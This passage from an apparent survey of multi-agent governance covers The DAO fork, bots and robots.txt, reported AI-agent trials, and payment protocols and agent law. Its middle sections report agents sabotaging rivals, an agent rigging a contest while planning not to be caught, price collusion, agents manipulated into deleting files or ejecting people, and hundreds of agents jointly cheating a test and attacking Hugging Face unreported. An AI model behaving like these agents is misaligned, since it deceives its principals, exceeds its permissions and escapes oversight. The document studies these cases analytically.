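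The case against letting the theft stand is that investors had agreed to a fund, and few of them could have found the flaw in its code. Treating the code as the whole agreement would give the money to whoever understood the flaw first. The theft also threatened people who had never invested in the fund. The price of ether fell by more than 35%. The attacker had also taken nearly 5% of all ether, and *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (2021) notes that Ethereum planned to give owners voting power in proportion to their ether, which would make anyone with 5% extremely influential.

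The fork showed that code on a blockchain is final only while enough people run the same version of the ledger. It did not settle who should be able to change a contract, because The DAO had no agreed procedure for such an emergency. Ethereum's later success is not evidence that the fork was necessary, since no one can observe what would have happened without it. Ethereum Classic is a poor comparison because most users had chosen to leave it.

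Contract designers have since added ways to change or correct a contract without splitting the ledger. In one of these, an upgrade procedure, users send requests to a fixed contract, which passes them to a second contract containing the rules. An administrator or a vote can replace the second contract, but whoever controls the replacement can also use that power to steal.

A delay between approving a change to a smart contract and applying it gives users time to object or withdraw. For example, firms A, B and C might use a smart contract to enforce the cap on their shared service. If A and B voted to lower C's share, a two-day delay would let C recover its deposit before the change took effect. But the same delay would hold up an urgent repair and could reveal the flaw to attackers before it was fixed.

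Designers can also have the contract hold a disputed payment until an arbitrator or jury decides who should get it. This helps with questions that code cannot settle, such as whether work was good enough, but the parties then have to trust the people who decide.

Power over the rules is a more persistent problem than mistakes in code, which are no longer the main concern. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on organisations like The DAO, reports that attacks through flawed code are infrequent. It describes reusing audited code as good practice, though combining code from different sources has led to at least two thefts. *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) cites studies in which a few large owners and core developers shaped decisions that were formally open to everyone.

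### Observing, excluding and changing the rules

| | Wikipedia's bots | robots.txt | The DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could observe violations** | Anyone, in the public edit history | The site's owner, in its server logs | Anyone, in the public ledger, but people disagreed about what counted as a violation |
| **Who could exclude an offender** | Any administrator | The site's owner, if it could recognise the crawler | No one under the contract's rules |
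| **Who could change the rule** | Editors, through public discussion | The site's owner, alone and at any time | A majority of the network, by adopting a new ledger |

Exclusion works best where a new identity is hard to get. Wikipedia expects bot operators to be experienced editors in good standing, and an operator who loses that standing cannot quickly replace it. Excluding a crawler is less effective because it can take a new name in seconds. Ethereum's users could recover the money taken from The DAO without identifying the attacker. Similarly, in the simulated fishery, returning an offender's catch worked better than expelling the offender.

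The way a rule changes also affects whether people accept it. A site owner can rewrite robots.txt in a minute, but crawler operators have no say and may ignore the new version. On Wikipedia, a dispute over which links Mathbot should put in its lists took two months and 17,500 words of discussion, and ended in a compromise that put the disputed links in a separate place. Ethereum's users acted within weeks but split into two networks.

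Cooperation may have held up better on Wikipedia because people had less to gain from breaking the rules, rather than because of these differences. A Wikipedia operator gains little from a disruptive bot, whereas a crawler's owner gets valuable data and The DAO's attacker stood to gain $50 million.

Comparing cases within one system can mislead too. The Bot Approvals Group sometimes approves bots without a trial, but only for the simple tasks it considers safest, so these bots could cause fewer problems than others even if trials are useful. A fairer test would be to waive the trial for a random half of low-risk requests and compare how often editors had to repair the results in each half. Researchers could also randomly assign different robots.txt files to many websites to separate the effect of a stricter rule from that of changes in traffic.

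## Open-ended trials and incidents with AI agents

Most of the programs on Wikipedia, the web and Ethereum did narrow jobs. An LLM agent with its own computer can work for hours on a broad instruction and has many more ways to help or hinder other agents. Since late 2025, companies and researchers have put such agents together in codebases, chat servers and markets whose rules did not specify what should happen when the agents' goals conflicted.

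### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial based on behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three copies of one model each had their own computer, and a fourth computer held a working Python program. Each agent had instructions to rewrite the program in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

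This conflict is harder than the one over the shared service, where every firm can have a workable share. Only one language could be used, and the instructions did not determine which. Yet all three agents stood to lose if they kept overwriting each other's work, because the program might then stop working.

Agents running on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own software. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

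- **Force:** an agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict, such as standing down.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Most runs with the older models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents realised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They apologised in notes, removed their sabotage and asked a human to step in.

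The 98% figure describes how the episodes ended, so it is a poor guide to the damage done before then. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent first locked out the others and later restored their access. Anthropic says that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. On a system with real customers, an hour of sabotage could do lasting harm even if the agents then stopped fighting.

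Every model faced the same scenario, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any single rate. But Anthropic tested only its own models, always in groups of identical copies, and no outside group has repeated the trial. Agents from different developers might be slower to trust an apology. The agents also had enough control over the fourth computer to lock each other out. An operator could have prevented the fight by letting only one agent replace the program, but someone would first have had to notice that the orders conflicted.

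### A contest to choose the winner

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents set up their own tournament to find out which programming language the program performed best in, and the winner took over the codebase. In one episode, the agent assigned to Rust expected Rust to win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself in its private reasoning not to be caught doing so. The other two agents lost, conceded and abandoned their users' instructions.

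Whether the losing agents served their principals depends on why those principals had chosen their languages. Suppose firm A wanted the program in Go because it expected Go to be fast. If a fair test showed that Rust was faster, A might be satisfied with Rust. But if A chose Go because its programmers knew no other language, the test measured the wrong thing, and A's agent gave up something it had no authority to give up.

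Continuing to fight would not have served A well either. If the agents were evenly matched, each had about a one in three chance of winning, and the fight might have destroyed the program. A fair contest offers similar odds without the damage, so all three principals might have agreed to one in advance. They would have had less reason to accept a contest whose measures the Rust agent had picked.

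The agents could also have stopped and asked their principals, as agents did in many of the other truces. Asking takes longer but leaves the decision with the people who gave the orders. A compromise would be to run the contest and treat its result as a recommendation until the principals confirm it. Anthropic sees a general tension here, since agents that decide more for themselves are more useful but harder for people to oversee and correct.

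### When identical agents make the same choice

Another of Anthropic's experiments closely resembled the shared service. Agents had to get their jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests.

Anthropic attributes failures like this partly to how similar the agents are. Copies of one model with similar information tend to act alike, even when they have many options. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time.

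Such similarity undermines safety margins that assume agents fail separately. If the shared service can handle 120 requests a minute and each of the three agents is capped at 30, the service can absorb one agent sending 60. But if all three run on the same model and one finds a reason to exceed the cap, the others may well find the same reason, and together they would send 180. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its test agents did, because they will have different backgrounds, but still less than people would.

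A lack of conflict can also be misleading, because agents can avoid conflict by working separately. In the game project, groups of up to 80 agents worked for 12 hours. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes but merged few of them into the main version, often because the changes clashed. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes. Telling the agents which roles to fill, or putting one in charge, made little difference.

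In a pricing game, the agents coordinated when they should have competed. Three to eight agents sold goods they had bought at the same wholesale price, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public list of offers. The firms in the Cournot market likewise divided products between them without communicating.

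Closing private channels is therefore not enough to prevent collusion, and a market can hardly hide its prices from buyers. But matching prices alone do not prove collusion, because sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price if competition left them almost no profit. A regulator would therefore need to check how far prices stayed above cost.

### Whose instructions an agent should obey

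Anthropic's three coding agents had clear orders that happened to conflict, but an agent that anyone can contact also has to work out whose orders to follow. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, access to a chat server and control of their own virtual computers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, and each had an owner who had set it up. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make them misbehave.

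The agents did most of what strangers asked unless it looked harmful. One gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who claimed to be running out of time. Another refused to reveal a social security number that was in an email, but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email.

One researcher impersonated an agent's owner by changing the display name on a chat account. In the channel where the agent and the researcher had already spoken, the agent checked the account's permanent ID and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the false name and followed orders to delete the files that held its memory and settings.

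An attacker could also manipulate an agent through the rules themselves. A researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for the chat server, stored in an online file that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added "holidays" with special instructions, and on one of them the agent tried to make other agents shut down. When the researcher added a list of banned members, the agent removed people from the server. It also sent the constitution to another agent without being asked. The agent never checked who was revising the rules.

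Shapira and colleagues conclude that such agents lack a "stakeholder model", a reliable picture of whom they serve, who else their actions affect and what they owe to each. The agents tended to satisfy whoever made the most recent, urgent or forceful request. A better prompt would not fully solve this, because a language model receives its instructions and the messages it reads as the same kind of text.

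The agents sometimes helped each other resist the researchers. One refused a researcher's request to move a file, while another had complied with a similar request. After reading each other's reports in a shared channel, they agreed to be more cautious. In another test, a researcher told two agents that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Both rejected the story, but they checked it by messaging the account that might have been stolen, and each took the other's agreement as further support.

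The researchers were looking for weaknesses, so these cases cannot show how often agents fail in ordinary use. One refusal is also weak evidence that an agent will resist later attempts, since several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded.

### Norms on a forum for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, lets only AI agents post. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), agents can join without linking their account to a human operator, and they earn reputation points called karma. Researchers can therefore use the site to study whether agents from many owners develop their own norms.

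In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected a month of activity by 148,000 agents. They grouped similar posts in the 189 communities with at least 100 posts, and a language model judged whether each group followed a clear shared pattern. In 130 communities (69%), at least one group did. But a shared pattern is weak evidence of a norm, since agents built on similar models may write alike without expecting anything of each other.

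A better test came when agents began to spam posts in a fixed format to create and trade digital tokens. These made up 57% of all posts that month and 96% on 9 February. They spread into 47 communities that had nothing to do with tokens. Agents in 30 of those communities discussed the spam, and in 21 of the 30 at least one agent posted a complaint about it.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) studied posts that might lead other agents to act. About 18% of posts contained words such as "run", "must" or "how to", and these drew a larger share of warning replies than other posts. Because the method counts keywords, it would also pick up a harmless remark about running a program. Replies to posts about actions may also be more likely to contain words such as "risky", whether or not the agents are enforcing anything.

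Both studies measured what agents wrote, and neither established that an objection changed anyone's behaviour. Some of the writing may also reflect the owners' wishes. One agent in *Agents of Chaos* posted on Moltbook because its owner had told it to write about its day. Another agent then put the first on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password, although the first had been trying to delete the password at the request of the person who had shared it. Without a way to check accusations or appeal against them, informal enforcement can punish the wrong agent.

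### Agents that trade for people

Agents cooperated more smoothly in a market among colleagues. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each employee told an agent what to sell and what to look for, and had a budget of $100. The agents bargained in ordinary language, without a set procedure or human approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

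The researchers also ran three copies of the market whose deals did not count. In two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals almost exactly as fair as people with Opus rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these markets and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. A marketplace that relies on complaints to find unfair treatment would therefore miss this kind of disadvantage.

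Participants were assigned models at random, so the price differences are good evidence that the model mattered. The smooth trading is weaker evidence about open markets. The traders were coworkers who had volunteered, and Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. *Project Deal* also says that no legal framework yet exists for agents that trade on people's behalf.

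Researchers can test harsher conditions in Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which agents for customers and businesses search, negotiate and pay. They can measure who benefits and how easily the agents can be manipulated. Its code is public, so other groups can repeat an experiment or change one rule at a time, which they cannot do with a one-time market run inside a company.

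### Cooperation that nobody had sanctioned

In July 2026, agents that were supposed to work alone organised themselves during an OpenAI test of hacking skills. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each in a separate environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave messages for each other in a shared software store, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find clues about how the test was scored.

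Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they worked together on ways to cheat. They developed rules for this work as they went. An agent could own a shared file, call a "HOLD" to make others wait, or veto a plan. When one file disappeared and its owner did not respond, a teammate waited, announced a countdown so that others could object, and then restored the file. The owner later thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead.

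After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. Some also ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing the test, because the results might help others.

The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did. Some asked each other what was allowed, and one cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue.

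METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack. This figure does not generalize to all agents, because most of the agents OpenAI started never used the board, and those that did were often already looking for ways to cheat. About 95% of the participants ran on one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI also set the dates that METR's investigation covered, and METR had to rely on error-prone AI agents to read most of the records.

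The incident is enough to show that separate environments do not guarantee separate behaviour, and that agents can build working institutions without a designer. It does not show how often this would happen elsewhere, or which of the unusual conditions were necessary.

### Telling wanted cooperation from unwanted

The attack was a success if judged only by how well the agents worked together. They shared information, respected each other's claims, settled some disputes and made sacrifices for the group. The pricing agents also did well by the usual measure, total earnings, because colluding sellers earn more between them than competing ones. If users keep switching to the models that earn the most, as in the simulated populations playing social dilemmas, collusion could spread as easily as honest cooperation.

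A rule system therefore has to specify whose gains and losses count. Suppose the agents of firms A, B and C agree to spread their requests evenly over each minute. All three firms benefit and no one else loses. If the agents instead agree to exaggerate their needs so that the operator buys more machines, the firms may still benefit, but the operator pays for them. Both agreements could begin with the same exchange of messages, so a ban on communication would block the first agreement, and the pricing game suggests it might not stop the second.

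Letting agents govern themselves does not solve this either. Ostrom's principles give a say to the people who use a resource, but Hugging Face was not a member of the message board and could not call a "HOLD". Someone has to represent outsiders, or the rules must forbid certain harms to them even if the members agree to those harms. The principals' consent matters too, because even harmless help between agents spoils a test meant to measure each one separately.

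Checking each agent separately can also miss a joint plan. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson gives the example of a hacking group that used Claude for espionage in 2025. The group divided the work into pieces that looked harmless and gave them to different agents. A monitor would have had to consider the pieces together to recognise the attack.

Developers cannot avoid the problem just by training agents to be more or less cooperative. Anderson reports that OpenAI partly blames the Hugging Face attack on training agents to take orders from other agents, which made them too ready to defer to the group. By contrast, after Anthropic trained Claude to run businesses and resist hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a simulated vending business. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

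## Protocols, identity and law between organisations

OpenAI and Anthropic could switch off the agents in their trials because they ran all of them. When agents from separate firms do business with each other, neither firm can inspect or stop the other's agent. The firms depend instead on technical standards both have adopted and on the law that applies to them as companies.

So far, usually only one side in such dealings uses an agent. Reid and colleagues cite Pactum, whose agents negotiate for Walmart within set limits while people negotiate for the suppliers. Since January 2026, some cardholders in Australia have been able to authorise an agent to buy things through Mastercard's Agent Pay. The shop and the banks can each see that an agent made the purchase.

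### One purchase between two agents

Suppose an employee of firm A authorises the firm's agent to spend up to $20,000 on new servers, and the agent negotiates with a seller's agent. The two can exchange messages through an open standard such as Agent2Agent (A2A). A similar standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects agents to tools and data. These standards set the format of messages, which an impostor can follow as easily as an honest agent.

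A's agent can identify itself by signing its web requests under Web Bot Auth, a draft standard that web crawlers can also use. A valid signature shows that the sender holds A's key, but not that A wants any servers.

For that, the agent needs signed permissions called mandates, which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies. Google launched the protocol in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. When no human is present to approve the final order, a purchase works like this:

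1. A's employee reviews the agent's limits on a screen run by ordinary software, not a language model, and signs them. This creates a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. Both contain the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. The seller sends the agent a signed checkout that lists the goods and the price.
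3. The agent signs a final version of both mandates. Each refers to the checkout by its hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the goods or the price.
4. The company that holds A's payment details checks the payment mandate before releasing them, and the seller checks the checkout mandate before completing the sale. Both must do this with ordinary code, even if a language model handles the conversation.
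5. The seller and its payment processor return signed receipts.

If the agent tries to spend $25,000, the sale fails the checks and does not go through. But the checks cannot stop a bad purchase within the limits, such as paying $19,000 for servers worth half as much.

AP2 is also weak at preventing repeat purchases. An agent must not present a mandate again unless its previous attempt failed, but AP2 relies on the agent to follow this rule, even though the protocol's designers treat the agent as a potential attacker. A faulty agent could present one mandate to two sellers at once, and the payment provider would have to notice the duplicate.

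The two sides can also sign the same terms but understand them differently. Reid and colleagues give the example of a coffee order with the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent reads this as 7 March, but a supplier elsewhere could read it as 3 July. They recommend that firms agree on a shared vocabulary and that both agents restate the terms in a fixed format before either commits.

A deal between software agents can bind their principals even if no person has read it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, recognises contracts formed by two programs. The United Nations' trade-law commission adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024, but it has no force until a country enacts it.

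After the sale, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what A's employee approved and what the seller offered. The rest of the negotiation is recorded in two separate sets of logs. Reid and colleagues suggest that each firm sign its own part of the record. A signature stops the firm from later denying that it vouched for the record, though it does not prove that the record is true.

Proof of a sale also does not prove delivery. If the seller ships eight servers instead of ten, every signature is still valid. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a procedure for such disputes between agents. It is a draft by a single author at a software company, not an agreed standard, and it expires in March 2027.

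### Who pays when an agent exceeds its authority

Suppose A's employee realises during the negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000, and lowers it in A's internal system. Reid and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the buyer's agent checked its limit only at the start and closed the deal above the new limit. A signed mandate for $20,000 could cause the same problem, because the seller checks the mandate and cannot see A's internal records.

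Agency law, which governs people who act for others, recognises two kinds of authority. Actual authority is what the principal has granted, while apparent authority is what the principal's conduct reasonably leads others to believe it has granted. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain that a principal is conventionally liable only for acts within either kind of authority. A would therefore probably have to pay for an $18,000 order, since the seller relied on a limit that A had signed. If the agent had ordered $25,000 worth of servers and the seller had not checked the mandate, A would have a stronger case for refusing to pay.

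These rules are harder to apply to software. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the seller personally, but a program has no money. Hadfield and Koh also expect instructions to become more general, and an instruction such as "go make $1 million" sets no clear limit on the agent's authority. Lawmakers could hold principals liable for everything their agents do, but few legal systems make people pay for what they could not foresee or control. Hadfield and Koh conclude that agents will probably need new liability rules.

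Payment rules do not settle the matter either. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* reports that card networks' liability rules and US rules on correcting payment errors (Regulation E) were designed for human payers. Regulation E also protects only consumers, so firm A could not rely on it. AP2 provides evidence for a dispute but leaves others to set the procedure for resolving it.

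The table shows the status of each standard or rule and whether it prevents a breach, detects it or only compensates for it.

| Step | Standard or rule | Status | Effect on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identifying the agent** | Web Bot Auth | Draft, September 2026 | Prevents impersonation, if the seller refuses unsigned requests |
| **Recording authority** | AP2 mandates | Voluntary, launched in 2025 | Prevents purchases outside the signed limits, if the other parties check |
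| **Agreeing terms** | Contract law, including the 1999 Act | In force | Compensates |
| **Keeping evidence** | AP2 receipts | Voluntary, launched in 2025 | Detects |
| **Resolving a dispute** | Stone's procedure | One author's draft, September 2026 | Would compensate |
| **Assigning liability** | Agency law | In force, but made for human agents | Compensates |

### Controls with and without common rules

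If A and the seller trade on the same marketplace, its operator can impose controls that neither firm could impose on the other. Reid and colleagues list shared identities, a log that nobody can secretly alter, and joint tests of agents from different firms. The operator can also delay the completion of each sale so that principals have time to cancel. That would have saved A from the $18,000 order, but it would slow every other sale too. Because the operator sees all the trades, it can also suspend sellers whose prices rise together.

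Without common rules, A controls only its own agent. It can cap the agent's spending, restrict its tools, set a maximum for deals with strangers, and treat everything another agent sends as untrusted. It can also adopt a voluntary identity standard, but this helps only with firms that check it.

Reid and colleagues identify several gaps that no existing organisation is in a position to fill:

- There are mature standards for digital credentials, but no widely trusted body issues them to agents. Let's Encrypt, a free service, does this for websites. A company that sells agents has no incentive to do it for agents it does not control.
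- Without a central provider, nobody can reliably tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Credentials that expire quickly reduce the problem, but they are impractical for agents that run for a long time.
- A reputation system has to withstand agents with many identities, as well as language models' tendency to pass on more praise than criticism. No system in use does both. On Moltbook, researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 agents each.
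- Nobody can halt a failure that is spreading across several platforms, and it is unclear whether an operator that tried would be legally protected.

### Proposals for registers

People and companies already have registered identities. Hadfield and Koh point out that a firm must register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts, and that registration makes others more willing to sign contracts with it. They suggest that every agent that makes contracts could likewise be registered to a person or company accountable for it.

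The EU's AI Act of 2024 places a limited duty of this kind on providers of certain high-risk systems, but it would probably not cover a shopping agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a broader proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach, modelled on company law. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record its function, its responsible deployer, the data it may access and its degree of autonomy, and would give the deployer some legal protections in return. *Law at the Speed of AI* itself proposes linking each registered agent to limits that its principal has signed. Software would check regulated actions against those limits in advance, much as AP2 does for payments.

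Hadfield and Koh also discuss making the agent a legal person, like a company, which could own assets and be sued. The seller could then recover its loss from the agent. But if A gave its agent only $100, the seller would recover almost nothing, so the law would have to set a minimum for the agent's assets. They suggest that agents may also need licences to work in fields such as law and finance.

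### Designed markets and digital institutions

A register identifies the agents in a market but does not change how the market works. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes designing markets specifically for agents. An important choice is how "permeable" to make such a market, meaning how much events inside and outside it can affect each other. If agents trade in their own currency and the operator controls its exchange for ordinary money, a crash among agents is less likely to spread beyond the market. However, a completely sealed market would be useless because agents could not buy anything for people. No single party can control permeability, since it depends on what all the participants do.

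Tomašev and colleagues would also give every user's agent the same budget to bid for shared resources, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The result should pass an "envy test": no user would prefer another's purchases and remaining budget to their own. Suppose A and B each get 100 credits to bid for time on the shared computing service. A has a deadline at noon and pays 60 for the morning, while B can wait and pays 10 for the night. The result passes if A prefers the morning and 40 credits to the night and 90, and B has the opposite preference.

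Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets do not guarantee equal results, because a more capable agent may bid better. In Anthropic's market among colleagues, the stronger model got better prices as both buyer and seller. People without agents would also need another way to be heard. If firms could buy extra credits with ordinary money, their budgets would not stay equal.

Registers and auctions do not settle whether a particular act is acceptable, and courts work much more slowly than agents. Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell have proposed digital institutions that could judge such acts quickly. Trivedi and colleagues say these would publish shared classifications of agents' behaviour, resolve ambiguous cases and adapt as circumstances change. Suppose a sales agent does not mention that the servers it is selling are second-hand. An institution could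 classify this as deception, and other agents could look up the ruling and stop buying from that seller. The institution could also settle cases that a contract does not cover.

A ruling still needs consequences. *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a governance graph that could supply them, since it specifies who may act, which acts are penalised, and how to record and review the evidence. The institution would also need to let people challenge its rulings, or they might not accept them.

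These proposals remain largely untested. The Cournot experiment tested a governance graph with only two firms, and Reid and colleagues reported in August 2026 that nobody had yet deployed designed agent economies at scale.

### Objections to stronger institutions

Someone has to pay for issuing identities, checking them and hearing appeals, and fees for this could keep out small traders. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise an identity system, but none has taken this on. The US standards agency NIST has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which *Governance by Design* (2026) lists among its sources, but a standard alone does not provide a service that issues and cancels identities.

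Registers also threaten privacy, because combining one with sales records could reveal everything a person's agents buy. AP2 limits this kind of exposure by having the agent show each party only the parts of a mandate which that party needs to check. A register could similarly keep owners' names secret unless a court asked for them, but sellers would then know less about who they were dealing with.

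The register's operator would have power over everyone who depends on it. If A could not trade without a registered agent, the operator could shut A out by cancelling one entry. An operator that also sold agents could use this power against its competitors' customers. Having several issuers would make this harder, but a careless issuer could then hand out identities to anyone. Reid and colleagues also warn that firms could become locked into one vendor's identity system.

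Some countries will not take part in registering agents. A firm could run its agents from one of them, or deploy them through a shell company that hides who is responsible. Sellers elsewhere could refuse unregistered agents, but they would also lose honest customers. A seller might instead accept small prepaid orders from unregistered agents and require registration for anything larger.

### When the model behind an agent changes

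Even a perfect register would not guarantee that an agent behaves as it did last month, because its owner may have replaced the model. An AP2 mandate identifies the agent by its key, and the specification has no rule about models. If the owner installs a new model and keeps the key, the new model can use the old mandate until it expires, and the seller sees no change. If the owner also changes the key, the agent needs a new mandate.

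Reputation has the same weakness. Suppose a seller's agent has handled 98 of 100 orders correctly, and the seller then switches to a cheaper model that gets only half of the next 20 right. The agent's overall record is now 108 out of 120, or 90%, which still looks good. Models can differ even more. In the board game with contracts, GPT-4.1 kept most of its promises and Qwen-3-30B kept hardly any.

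If the record were erased whenever the model changed, a firm could clear a bad record by making a trivial update, just as it could by taking a new name, and an honest firm would lose its good record by fixing a security flaw. A firm could also change how its agent acts without changing the model, by rewriting the agent's instructions.

A better solution is to keep the record and mark each change on it. Buyers could then see that the seller's agent had got only 10 of 20 orders right since the switch. The seller would remain liable for every order, whichever model had handled it. But this relies on firms to report changes honestly. To verify a report, others would need a trusted host or certified software, as they would for programs that read each other's code.

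Hadfield and Koh also ask whether agents should be able to sell their records. If they could, a firm might buy a trusted name and use it for an untested model. Agents may also be able to erase or falsify their records. Hadfield and Koh cite the economist Harry Pei, who showed in a theoretical model that cooperation always breaks down if long-lived players can manipulate their records, but can sometimes survive if players stay for a moderate time.

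Permissions are easier to manage than reputations, because the principal can withdraw them. A could cancel its agent's spending authority whenever it changes the model, test the new model with a limit of $500, and restore the full limit once that model has performed well. Mandates that expire quickly would also help, since few would still be valid after the change.
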